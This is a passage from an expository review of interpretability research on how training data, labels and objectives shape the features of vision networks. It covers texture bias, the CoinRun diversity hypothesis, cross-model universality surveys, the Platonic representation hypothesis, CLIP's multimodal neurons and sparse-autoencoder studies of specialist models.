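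Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties equally good predictors of the label. If every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, for example, a network can use either cue. After training, probes could always read one cue much better than the other. They read colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes they read the weaker cue less well than in the untrained network, even though that cue predicted every label correctly.

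Importance and frequency do not predict this, because two cues that always occur together are equally frequent and useful. How easily a network can extract a cue evidently matters too. The order is also the reverse of the texture bias in ImageNet networks, so convolutional networks do not have a fixed preference for texture. The result may depend on how easily a network can extract the textures in a particular set of images.

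Suppose a breed's coat and ears identify it equally well, but the coat is easier to extract from the start. By analogy, training would strengthen fur detectors and might leave ear shape less readable than before. This would fit the InceptionV1 unit that looked like a detector for dogs' heads but responded mostly to fur. However, nobody in these experiments measured whether coats are easier to extract than ears. Photographs also often hide one of the two cues, so learning both should improve a network's accuracy.

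When one property always predicted the label and another only tended to accompany it, the second usually stayed as easy to decode as before training or became harder to decode. It became slightly easier to decode only when the two properties matched in 90% of images. So if the coat always identified a breed, the model would probably not develop a detector for collars just because half the dogs of that breed wore one.

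An easy cue can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy cue and the other half a hard one. The network relied on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time. The experiment used no images and only 256 training examples, so it shows that this is possible, but not that it happens with visual cues such as ears.

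### The same images with different labels

The experiments on irrelevant properties also isolate the effect of labels. Hermann and Lampinen used one pool of images, in which the three properties were unrelated, and changed only which property the network had to name. They then measured how similarly two networks' activations grouped the images. The similarity was 0.62 between two networks trained to name shapes and 0.41 between two trained to name textures. Networks trained on different properties were less similar to each other than to an untrained network.

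This is cleaner evidence for the influence of labels than any comparison between ImageNet and Places, because the kinds of images stay the same. By analogy, if all breeds shared one label, the difference between floppy and pointed ears should become harder, but not impossible, to read from the later layers. The analogy is imperfect because a floppy ear, unlike a coloured triangle, probably can't be read from the network before training, so with coarse labels the network might never learn the difference.

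Fine-grained labels such as dog breeds may produce coat detectors at least as readily as detectors for ears and muzzles. Hermann and colleagues point out that many breeds have similar shapes, so a network may need texture to tell them apart. On this view, breed labels explain some of ImageNet's texture bias.

To test whether the labels are responsible, they trained the convolutional layers of ResNet-50 with objectives that need no class labels, then trained new upper layers to classify ImageNet:

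| Training of the convolutional layers | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 21.9% |
| Recognising altered copies of the same image (Exemplar) | 14.4% |
| Naming the angle by which an image is rotated | 32.3% |
| Matching altered copies of the same image (SimCLR) | 37.0% |
| ImageNet labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% |

Without labels, the shape bias was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but every version still gave mostly texture answers. The last two rows suggest that SimCLR's advantage comes from its image alterations, such as blur and distorted colours, rather than from the absence of labels. But the new upper layers learned from the ordinary ImageNet labels in every case, so breed labels could still have influenced the answers.

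Coarser labels do not remove the texture bias. Ecoset has 565 basic-level categories, such as "dog" rather than "beagle". The ordinary ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on it had a shape bias of 34%, compared with 20% to 22% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This difference is consistent with the argument about breeds, but ecoset also has different photographs, and the training settings differed. Breed labels may contribute to the texture bias, but they cannot be its only cause.

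### Variety and the diversity hypothesis

The training set might also reward a network for memorising particular pictures instead of learning general features. According to the diversity hypothesis, features that people can interpret tend to form if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at the relevant level, such as objects or small visual patterns. The reasoning is that interpretable features are usually general, and a network that can succeed by memorising does not need general features. The hypothesis is not meant to imply that variety is always sufficient, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

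The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can vary the number of training levels without changing the rules or the kinds of object. The network has five convolutional layers, sees one frame at a time, chooses the next move and estimates the chance of completing the level. After the network was trained on unlimited levels, its third convolutional layer contained features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. These features were directions in the layer's activation space, though most were close to a single channel.

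The researchers then trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two of the researchers independently scored eight features per network by how consistently each feature picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense. For each set, the table gives the share of features they judged interpretable and the two networks' average success on levels not used in training.

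| Training levels | Rater 1, run 1 | Rater 2, run 1 | Rater 1, run 2 | Rater 2, run 2 | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 9% | 15% | 4% | 63% |
| 300 | 23% | 9% | 14% | 6% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 45% | 26% | 24% | 45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 56% | 54% | 73% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 90% | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 70% | 96% | 78% | 99% |

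On average, the share rose from 20% with 100 training levels to 84% with 100,000. All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so even those trained on few levels had learned to complete them. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

The ratings are rough, and the two raters gave the first network very different scores, 53% and 9%. Ratings did not clearly rise up to 1,000 levels, although success on new levels was already improving. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because the estimates of a network that had memorised its levels changed more smoothly. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could exaggerate it. The researchers call the results illustrative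 and the hypothesis highly unproven.

CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed mostly to memorise arrangements of colours. Beyond the first layer, feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of colour. To add variety at a lower level, the researchers retrained the network with randomly generated characters and objects, and also tried adding noise to the images, but neither improved the visualizations. They suspect that small configurations of pixels were still enough to play the game. If so, variety matters only when it makes such shortcuts fail.

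The task may matter for the same reason. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, examined networks that learned to predict CoinRun's rewards rather than to play the game. The networks predicted well on ordinary test data, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and made large errors on unusual scenes.

If the hypothesis holds for photographs, networks trained on ImageNet develop recognisable dog-part detectors partly because its dogs vary in breed, pose and surroundings. A network trained on the same number of pictures of one beagle in one garden should not develop them. The CoinRun experiment makes this plausible but does not test it, because its network was small, learned from rewards and saw simple drawings 64 pixels wide.

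### Which experiments look inside the network

The studies differ in how directly they bear on detectors:

| Study | What changed in training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Usefulness of texture | Answers |
| Hermann and colleagues | Crops, colours, blur and noise | Answers, plus probes of ordinary ImageNet networks |
| Lu and colleagues | Blur, contrast and colour over time | Answers, influential image regions and grouping of activations |
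| Hermann and Lampinen | Labels and agreement between cues | Probes and similarity of activations, before and after training |
| CoinRun experiment | Number of game levels | Ratings of features and success in the game |

Hermann and Lampinen provide the best evidence about how cues affect internal features, because they knew exactly how well each cue predicted the label and compared the same layers before and after training. But they used probes, and a probe cannot show whether the network uses the information it detects. Only the CoinRun researchers looked for features that respond to particular kinds of object.

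They also checked that the network used some of these features. In a network trained on unlimited levels, they edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When the original network played with invisible buzzsaws, they caused failures in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore have detected buzzsaws in some other way that the search for interpretable features had missed.

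## Comparing large collections of trained models

Most of the experiments so far compared a handful of networks, often trained for the purpose. In surveys, researchers instead examine dozens or hundreds of existing models to find what they have in common. Surveys cover far more variety than a single experiment can, but nobody chose the models' training sets with a comparison in mind.

### Scoring how widely a dimension is shared

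In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They showed each model 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 categories of everyday objects, and recorded the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the output.

The units of different models do not correspond to one another, so the researchers described each model by which photographs it treats as similar. The similarity of photographs i and j is

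Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the list of activations for photograph i, and σ is a scale chosen for each model. The result is 1 if the activations are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The researchers then approximated the whole table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension k gives every photograph a loading wᵢₖ of zero or more, and the loadings minimise

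Σ over i and j of (Sᵢⱼ − Σₖ wᵢₖwⱼₖ)².

Two photographs count as similar if they have high loadings on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high loadings for food and another for green things. Each dimension is a pattern of loadings over the same photographs in every model, rather than a unit or a direction in a layer, so researchers can compare models of any design.

For each pair of models, the researchers matched the dimensions one to one in the way that maximised their total agreement. The agreement between two dimensions with loadings w and v is the squared cosine, (w · v)² / (‖w‖²‖v‖²). Suppose the photographs show a beagle, a spaniel, a sofa and a lamp. If one dimension has the loadings 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the other has 1, 1, 1 and 0, their agreement is 2² / (2 · 3) = 0.67.

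Since loadings are never negative, even unrelated dimensions overlap a little. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the photographs of one model 1,000 times and found the level of agreement, *a*, that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. They rescaled each agreement *s* to (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and replaced negative results with zero. A dimension's universality score is its average rescaled agreement with its matches in the other 161 models.

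The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.047 for untrained networks. Factoring a single model's similarities several times from different random starts gave a median agreement of 0.84, well above the top score of 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions are far from identical across models.

### What the shared dimensions are about

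To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers asked people recruited online to judge 1,059 of them. For each dimension, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings and decided whether they showed the same kind of object or concept, looked alike, both or neither. For 78% of the least shared dimensions, most raters saw no pattern, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. For 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, most raters saw a common concept, with or without a similar appearance.

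Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but a calculation without human judges led to a similar conclusion. Differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variance in loadings in the most widely shared tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least shared tenth. The remaining variance was between photographs of the same kind of object.

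The widely shared dimensions are broad. One for prepared food had a score of 0.30, and one for plants had 0.29. Another, with a score of 0.15, resembles a detector for roundness more than one for wheels. It gave high loadings to wheels, but also to dials and other round objects, often metallic, and eight of 11 raters said its photographs shared an appearance and not a concept.

Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities between photographs. This loss had almost no correlation with the dimension's universality, or how widely it is shared across models. Dimensions that rarely recur in other models, and that people mostly cannot interpret, account for as much of how a model groups photographs as widely shared ones do.

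### Comparing training sets within the survey

Some of the models differ mainly in their training data, which allowed three comparisons. One involves ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Training sets | Models | What was similar | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 6 and 6 | Families of design | No significant difference |
| Seven web collections | 7 CLIP models | Design and objective | Varied less than among seven models picked at random |
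| Faces, scenes or two sets of varied objects | 4 versions of AlexNet | Design and objective | 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 and 0.106 for objects |

The four versions of AlexNet learned without labels, so labels cannot explain why the one trained on faces scored lowest. A shortage of images cannot explain it either, because the face collection is more than twice as large as ImageNet. The narrow subject matter is a plausible cause, but the researchers warn that the collections' size and subject varied together.

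The training task made a clearer difference. The survey includes 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks. Among these, networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest, and the one trained to remove noise scored lowest. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.125, compared with 0.050 for the four versions of AlexNet. The researchers conclude that no single factor, whether design, objective or training data, accounts for universality across the whole survey.

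Most of the models come from a survey by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), which tested how well models predict brain activity. Mahner and colleagues cite it as evidence that training data and objective often affect these predictions more than a model's design does, and they describe their own results for the four versions of AlexNet as consistent with it. Training data may therefore affect how well a model matches the brain even where it has little effect on the average universality score.

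### Whether the survey contradicts the dependence on data

Two of the three comparisons found that the training set had little effect, and the dimensions that recurred most were about kinds of objects. These results are unexpected if the later features depend on the training data, because models trained on different images should then have less in common in their later layers.

Scores from other layers partly resolve the conflict. The researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, scoring each model against the others at the same depth. Average universality was 0.377 a tenth of the way through, 0.349 halfway and 0.243 at nine-tenths, compared with 0.196 in the penultimate layer. Models therefore share the least in the layers that should depend most on the data. Object-related dimensions are the most widely shared in the penultimate layer, but that layer as a whole is less shared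 than the earlier ones. Comparisons between depths are inexact because each depth has its own set of dimensions to match.

The models were also trained on similar data. Sixty-four of them learned to classify the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and others learned from ImageNet photographs without the labels. Most web collections also contain many images of animals, food and plants. Dimensions for these subjects could recur across models because the training sets are similar, even if every later feature depended on the data.

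A universality score depends on which other models are in the survey. Few of them were similar to the network trained on faces. Among 161 other face networks, it might have scored high and an ImageNet network low. The test photographs also put the face network at a disadvantage, because features for telling people apart hardly vary across pictures of objects and so barely affect the similarities. The ranking of the models remained much the same (a correlation of 0.81) when the researchers used ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms, but these were still pictures of objects.

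The groups were too small to rule out sizeable effects. The two groups of ImageNet models differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, but with six models in each, the margin of error is more than one standard deviation in either direction. In another comparison, ten networks trained without labels differed by 1.76 standard deviations between types of objective, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The CLIP result has a different weakness, which is that seven models picked at random also differ in design and objective, so they should vary more than seven CLIP models even if the training data had no effect.

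Fifty dimensions are also too few to include many detectors for object parts. If the dimensions divided the categories evenly, each would cover about 37. Floppy ears would probably fall under a general dimension for animals, and two models could have the same 50 dimensions even if only one had a floppy-ear detector. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot recover features in superposition. When they tried other numbers of dimensions, the ranking of the models was nearly the same with 10, 30 or 100 as with 50, but it changed more with 200, so finer dimensions might change the comparison.

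The comparisons use averages over all of a model's dimensions. Replacing a dimension that scores 0.30, such as the one for food, with one that scores zero would lower a model's average by 0.30/50 = 0.006, which is only slightly more than the 0.004 difference between the two AlexNets trained on varied objects. Two models can also have the same average while sharing different dimensions with other models. For example, one might share dog dimensions with one group of models, while the other shares street dimensions with another group. To detect this, researchers would have to list the dimensions that recur only among models with a particular kind of training set.

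### Ecoset and ImageNet

In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) had more control because they trained their own networks. They also created the ecoset dataset, choosing its basic-level categories from concrete nouns common in film and television subtitles. Unlike ImageNet, it has categories for people ("man", "woman" and "child").

The researchers used two network designs, AlexNet and a ten-layer network called vNet. They trained ten copies of each on each dataset, starting from different random weights, so that they could distinguish chance differences between training runs from the effect of the data. For every pair of test pictures, they measured how differently each layer responded to the two, and compared the results with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures.

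In the last layers, networks trained on ecoset matched the brain's higher visual areas better than networks trained on ImageNet did. In tests with 1,200 natural scenes, ecoset training increased the share of explainable variance that the models captured by up to 13 percentage points for AlexNet and 17 for vNet. The ImageNet version of AlexNet did better in some earlier layers, but all of those layers matched the higher areas less well than the last ones did. For early visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges, neither training set had a consistent advantage. One would expect this pattern if the training data mainly affects the later layers.

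Ecoset has more images and fewer categories than ImageNet, so Mehrer and colleagues also made trimmed versions of both datasets with equal numbers of images and categories. Ecoset's advantage persisted in layers seven to ten of vNet. The trimmed datasets still differed in their choice of categories, which determines both the images and the labels.

The gain was largest for people and animals, even though only 19% of ecoset's categories are animate, compared with 39% of ImageNet's. More pictures of animals therefore did not make the representation of them more brain-like. The researchers suggest that the choice of categories may matter, or that it may help to learn "dog" instead of a hundred breeds, which would be an effect of labels.

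The study also counted units that responded significantly more to faces than to places. In the deepest layers, their share rose from 9.3% with ImageNet to 12.2% with ecoset in AlexNet, and from 4.3% to 6.9% in vNet. Neither dataset has a class called "face", but ecoset has classes such as "man" that faces help identify. Units that simply prefer round objects could also pass this test, but the test was the same for both training sets, so the increase still shows that the data affects how many units pass it.

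### What models keep in their last layers

Models also differ in how much simple visual information their final layers retain. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared four large models. A vision transformer (ViT) and the convolutional network ConvNeXt were classifiers. The other two were DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that learns to predict the next pixel of an image.

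They measured whether images that are close together in one layer are also close in another. For N images, the information imbalance from layer A to layer B is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A).

The result is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same in both layers (an average rank of 1) and about 1 if they are unrelated (an average rank of about N/2). With the 10,000 images in this study, a value of 0.4 means that an image's nearest neighbour in A is on average its 2,000th nearest in B.

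Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best. However, the last layers of DINOv2 predicted those of ViT better (about 0.6) than the reverse (up to 0.4), so DINOv2 appears to hold information that ViT lacks.

To find out what this information might be, Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by three simple properties: edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. They then checked how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to one of the same groups. About 15% would by chance, but in the early layers the figure was above 48% for all four models. It fell considerably in the last layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

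In one example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the nearest neighbours in the last layers of every model except iGPT were all dogs, often of the same breed. DINOv2's neighbours also had green outdoor backgrounds, while some of ConvNeXt's showed dogs on logs or wooden floors. DINOv2 was trained without breed labels, so if this example is typical, similarities between dogs of one breed do not depend on such labels. One photograph is not enough to establish that, and a model could group dogs by breed without having a feature that detects ears.

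Mahaut and Baroni attribute the differences to the training objective. A classifier can discard the colour of the grass once it has recognised the dog, whereas predicting the next pixel depends on such details. DINOv2 also learned from different images than the classifiers and is more than three times their size, so the objective may not be the only cause. The results still show that the final layers of two models can encode the same object category but differ in what else they represent.

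### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the world, as models see only their training sets. If models become more alike as they improve, the choice of training set should matter less and less.

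"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations of different models to converge. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations work well for all of them, so broadly trained models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

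"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training sets, using images from Places365. For each image, the k nearest neighbours are found in two models, and the score is the fraction that the models share. If k = 10 and four neighbours are shared, the score is 0.4. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

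Mahner and colleagues' results support this only in part. In their survey, the network with the narrowest training set had the lowest score of its group, as the hypothesis predicts. But across models, universality barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or the number of weights (0.08). The two surveys measured different things, since models can share neighbours without sharing a particular dimension. ImageNet accuracy is also a narrower measure of ability than success on many tasks.

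Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for models that learn which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, training brings the similarity of two observations a and b, measured by multiplying their lists of activations entry by entry and adding up the products, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero if a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

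Suppose that beds appear in 5% of the photographs in a collection, lamps in 10% and both in 4%. By chance, both would appear in 0.5%, so the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3. In a second collection with as many beds and lamps but with both in only 1% of the photographs, the logarithm is 1. A model that reached the ideal solution would represent beds and lamps as more similar after training on the first collection than on the second. By this argument, models should learn the same representation only from training sets in which things occur together equally often. This explains why large and varied collections might produce similar models, while a collection of faces and a collection of bedrooms would not.

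Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot form similar representations of information that only one of them receives, and that a specialised system may do better with a representation of its own. The similarity between vision and language models rose with ability but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot or a little. CLIP models also became less similar to language models after additional training to classify ImageNet photographs.

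### How much convergence remains after correction

The case for convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. For measures that compare overall structure, such as CKA, the score expected from unrelated layers grows with d/n, where d is the number of units and n the number of test images. For measures that count shared nearest neighbours, the expected score is k/(n − 1) regardless of d, where k is the number of neighbours compared. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, that is about 0.01.

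Depth makes the problem worse, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 scores produced by chance will usually be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling and rescaling, as Mahner and colleagues do for universality scores. They repeat the whole comparison for each shuffle, including the search for the best pair of layers. Suppose two wide models have a raw score of 0.40 and 5% of their shuffled comparisons exceed 0.35, while two narrower models have a raw score of 0.30 and 5% of their shuffled comparisons exceed 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.08 for the wide models and 0.13 for the narrower ones, so the narrower models have more in common beyond chance despite their lower raw score.

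Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

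These tests do not show how much vision models agree with one another, because each pair included a language model. The correction would probably change the results of the comparison of 78 vision models very little, since that comparison relied on shared neighbours.

Others dispute that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, even after correction, larger vision and language models also agree more on how images are connected across the whole collection. The evidence gets weaker as the comparison requires a closer match in exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the strictness of the criteria. Under the Platonic hypothesis, they argue, models should agree by the strictest standard, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, which is one of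 the weakest standards.

Shared neighbours are also weak evidence that two models have the same detectors. Both may place a beagle closest to other beagles, one because of the ears and the other because of the coat, so models that converge in this sense can still differ greatly in which parts they detect.

### Matching individual features across models

Other researchers look directly for the same feature in several models, as Olah and colleagues did by eye when they found curve detectors in several networks. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues (2023) on "Rosetta neurons", units in different vision models that respond to the same visual patterns. Mahner and colleagues describe work by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), who trained a single "universal" sparse autoencoder on several models at once to find directions, rather than individual units, that the models share.

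Both methods can in principle find much narrower features, such as detectors for ears or wheels, than a survey with 50 dimensions per model. They are harder to apply to many models, because researchers have to align the activations of all the models and match thousands of features. Methods that search for what models share can also overlook features that only one training set produces. To study the effect of the data, researchers would need to apply both methods to networks that differ only in their training images or labels, and examine the unmatched features as carefully as the matched ones.

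## Individual models whose unusual detectors trace to their data

Besides surveying models for shared features, researchers can start from a feature that seems peculiar to one model and ask what in its training set could have produced it. In most of the many recorded cases, they inferred the link to the data without changing the data to test it.

### People and places in CLIP

CLIP learned from images and captions gathered from the web. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last convolutional layer of the image-processing half of four CLIP models. One unit responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". The paper calls such units multimodal because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. For comparison, it shows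 a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Researchers found a unit that responds to Donald Trump in every CLIP model they studied. They labelled about 650 images that activated one of these units to different degrees. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit more weakly.

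Goh and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to develop a dedicated unit for a person who appears often in the training data and provokes strong reactions. The data dates from 2019, and they think data from 2016 would probably have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton as well. They did not test this by training a model on older data.

Goh and colleagues' findings on places show that frequency in the training data does not fully explain which units a model has. All the models have a unit for Australia, but some seem to have none for the United Kingdom. They suggest that a model can represent the United Kingdom with a unit for Europe, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent and so has no such larger group. A model can also have information about a place without having a unit for it. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often recognise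 photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no unit for the city.

A feature visualization for a unit that responds to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers did not recognise until they learned that it is the title of a South African television drama. Optimisation is very unlikely to produce this title by chance, so even without an experiment, the visualization is convincing evidence that the title appeared in the training data.

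It is harder to tell whether multimodal units come from the captions or from the way CLIP uses them. Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict caption text word by word instead of matching images with captions, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that learning from captions matters more than the matching objective, but they report no measurement of the similarity.

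### Comparing CLIP with DINOv2

Besides the feature for Brazil, Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Germany. It responds to the Brandenburg Gate, the uniforms of the national football team and Oktoberfest, but not to landmarks elsewhere in Europe. Another CLIP feature responds to accidents, including photographs of car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of collisions. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of these examples. DINOv2 had features for visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but apparently none that covered accidents in every style.

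The researchers fitted both autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, so the choice of fitting images alone cannot explain the difference. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks such features is weaker than the evidence that CLIP has them, because the researchers found the features by inspecting examples and then searched for the nearest match in a single DINOv2 autoencoder. Another autoencoder, or one fitted on news photographs and cartoons, might have contained a better match. As with Brazil, the two models differ in their training objective as well as their training images.

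Stevens and colleagues tested whether CLIP's output depends on some of its features. When they reduced a feature for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. This kind of test shows that a feature affects the output, but not which part of the training produced it.

DINOv2 does have features for some broad categories, although it learned without captions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, scored how well its features match groups of ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the narrowest category in a standard hierarchy that includes all the classes activating it, and computed

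coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of ImageNet classes in that category).

A feature that is active for six of a category's eight classes has a coverage of 0.75. In layer 36 of 40, 90 features were active for several classes and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays together. Across all layers, 479 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six among the same number of random directions.

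The members of these groups look alike, but a photograph of a wrecked car and a cartoon of a plane crash do not. Captions may therefore matter most for features that connect things that look different. To test this, researchers would have to train two models on the same photographs, one with captions and one without.

### A child's view

One such comparison used video from a camera on a child's head. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examines CVCL, a convolutional network that learned to match what one child saw between the ages of 6 and 25 months with what adults said to the child. Its training set consists of 600,285 video frames and 37,500 utterances. The training video is 61 hours long, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

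Ke and colleagues labelled CVCL's units with CLIP-Dissect, using a list of 30,427 words. CLIP-Dissect gave some units object names that do not occur in the recorded speech, such as "rug". To check the labels, they took the unit that best matched an object's name, showed the network four pictures and recorded which one activated the unit most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | What it learned from | Objects named in the speech | Other objects |
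|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | One child's video and the speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| DINO-S | The same video, without the speech | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | Web images and captions | 91.6% | 88.7% |

CVCL and DINO-S have the same architecture and learned from the same video, but only CVCL also learned from speech. They did about equally well, so speech is not necessary for a model to develop units that pick out these objects, even the ones the adults named.

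The scores are probably too high for all four networks, because the researchers used the same collection of object pictures to label the units and to test them, and could only test objects for which they had found a unit. CLIP-Dissect also gives every unit a label, whether or not the unit detects anything nameable. Even in a version of CVCL with random weights, the labels included about 28% of the 200 object classes, compared with just under 50% in the trained version, so many of the trained network's labels could also be spurious.

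Ke and colleagues also used CKA to compare CVCL's layers with those of CLIP and the ImageNet network. The early layers were fairly similar, but CVCL's last layer had very little in common with any layer of the other two. CVCL and the ImageNet network also had similar numbers of labelled concepts for colours and other simple properties in their early layers, but CVCL had fewer for objects and scenes in its later layers.

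Ke and colleagues attribute the difference in the later layers to the limited variety of what one child sees. This is plausible, but CVCL and the ImageNet network also had different training objectives. The comparison also used ImageNet photographs, which favours features learned from ImageNet. They had no access to the child's video, so they could not check how often a rug appears or what else is in view with it.

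Some of what is unusual about these models may come from the camera rather than the child. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) compared how models arrange the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that those trained on children's video were most similar to one trained on video from cameras worn by adults. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours of video from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM*. Researchers could use it to train one network per child and check whether each network's detectors match the contents of that child's home.

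### Whether specialist features come from the model or the autoencoder

A model trained on aircraft or human tissue might have features that a general model lacks. Researchers usually look for these features by fitting a sparse autoencoder to the model's activations on images like those it was trained on. But an autoencoder describes how activations vary across the images it is fitted on. If those images all show aircraft, many of its features will be about parts of aircraft, even if the model never learned anything special about those parts.

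In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) took a ConvNeXt with ImageNet weights, trained it further to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and fitted an autoencoder with 8,192 candidate features on photographs from the same aircraft collection. One feature responds mainly to rear landing gear, and the 50 image patches that activated it most all came from pictures of Boeing 737s. Others respond mainly to airliner windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

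For eight selected features, Sharma blurred the area around the patch that activated the feature. This changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when a random area of the same image was blurred. Setting the feature to zero throughout the image never changed the prediction. The features thus point to regions that affect the network's prediction, but the prediction does not depend on any one of them.

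Neither test shows that the features came from training on aircraft. ImageNet includes aeroplane classes, so the network may already have had features for landing gear before that training. Checking this would require fitting the same kind of autoencoder to the original ImageNet network, using the same aircraft photographs.

In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared PLUTO, a small vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, with a transformer of matching design trained on ImageNet without labels. They applied the same autoencoder method to both and measured how closely each feature's activation followed the number of cells of a given type in an image.

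PLUTO's best feature for plasma cells, a type of immune cell, had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of those cells. Its best features for other cell types had lower correlations: 0.63 for lymphocytes, 0.38 for macrophages, 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts. In the ImageNet model, all the correlations were weak. This difference is good evidence that the plasma-cell feature depends on PLUTO's own training, although the cell counts came from another machine-learning model and may contain errors.

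PLUTO's features also followed the usual order, with simple features in early layers and more specific ones later. In the first six of its 12 layers, the features mainly tracked colour and brightness, and a distinct plasma-cell feature appeared only in the tenth. Before that, the features that best matched plasma cells were more closely related to lymphocytes.

### Pathology models against general models

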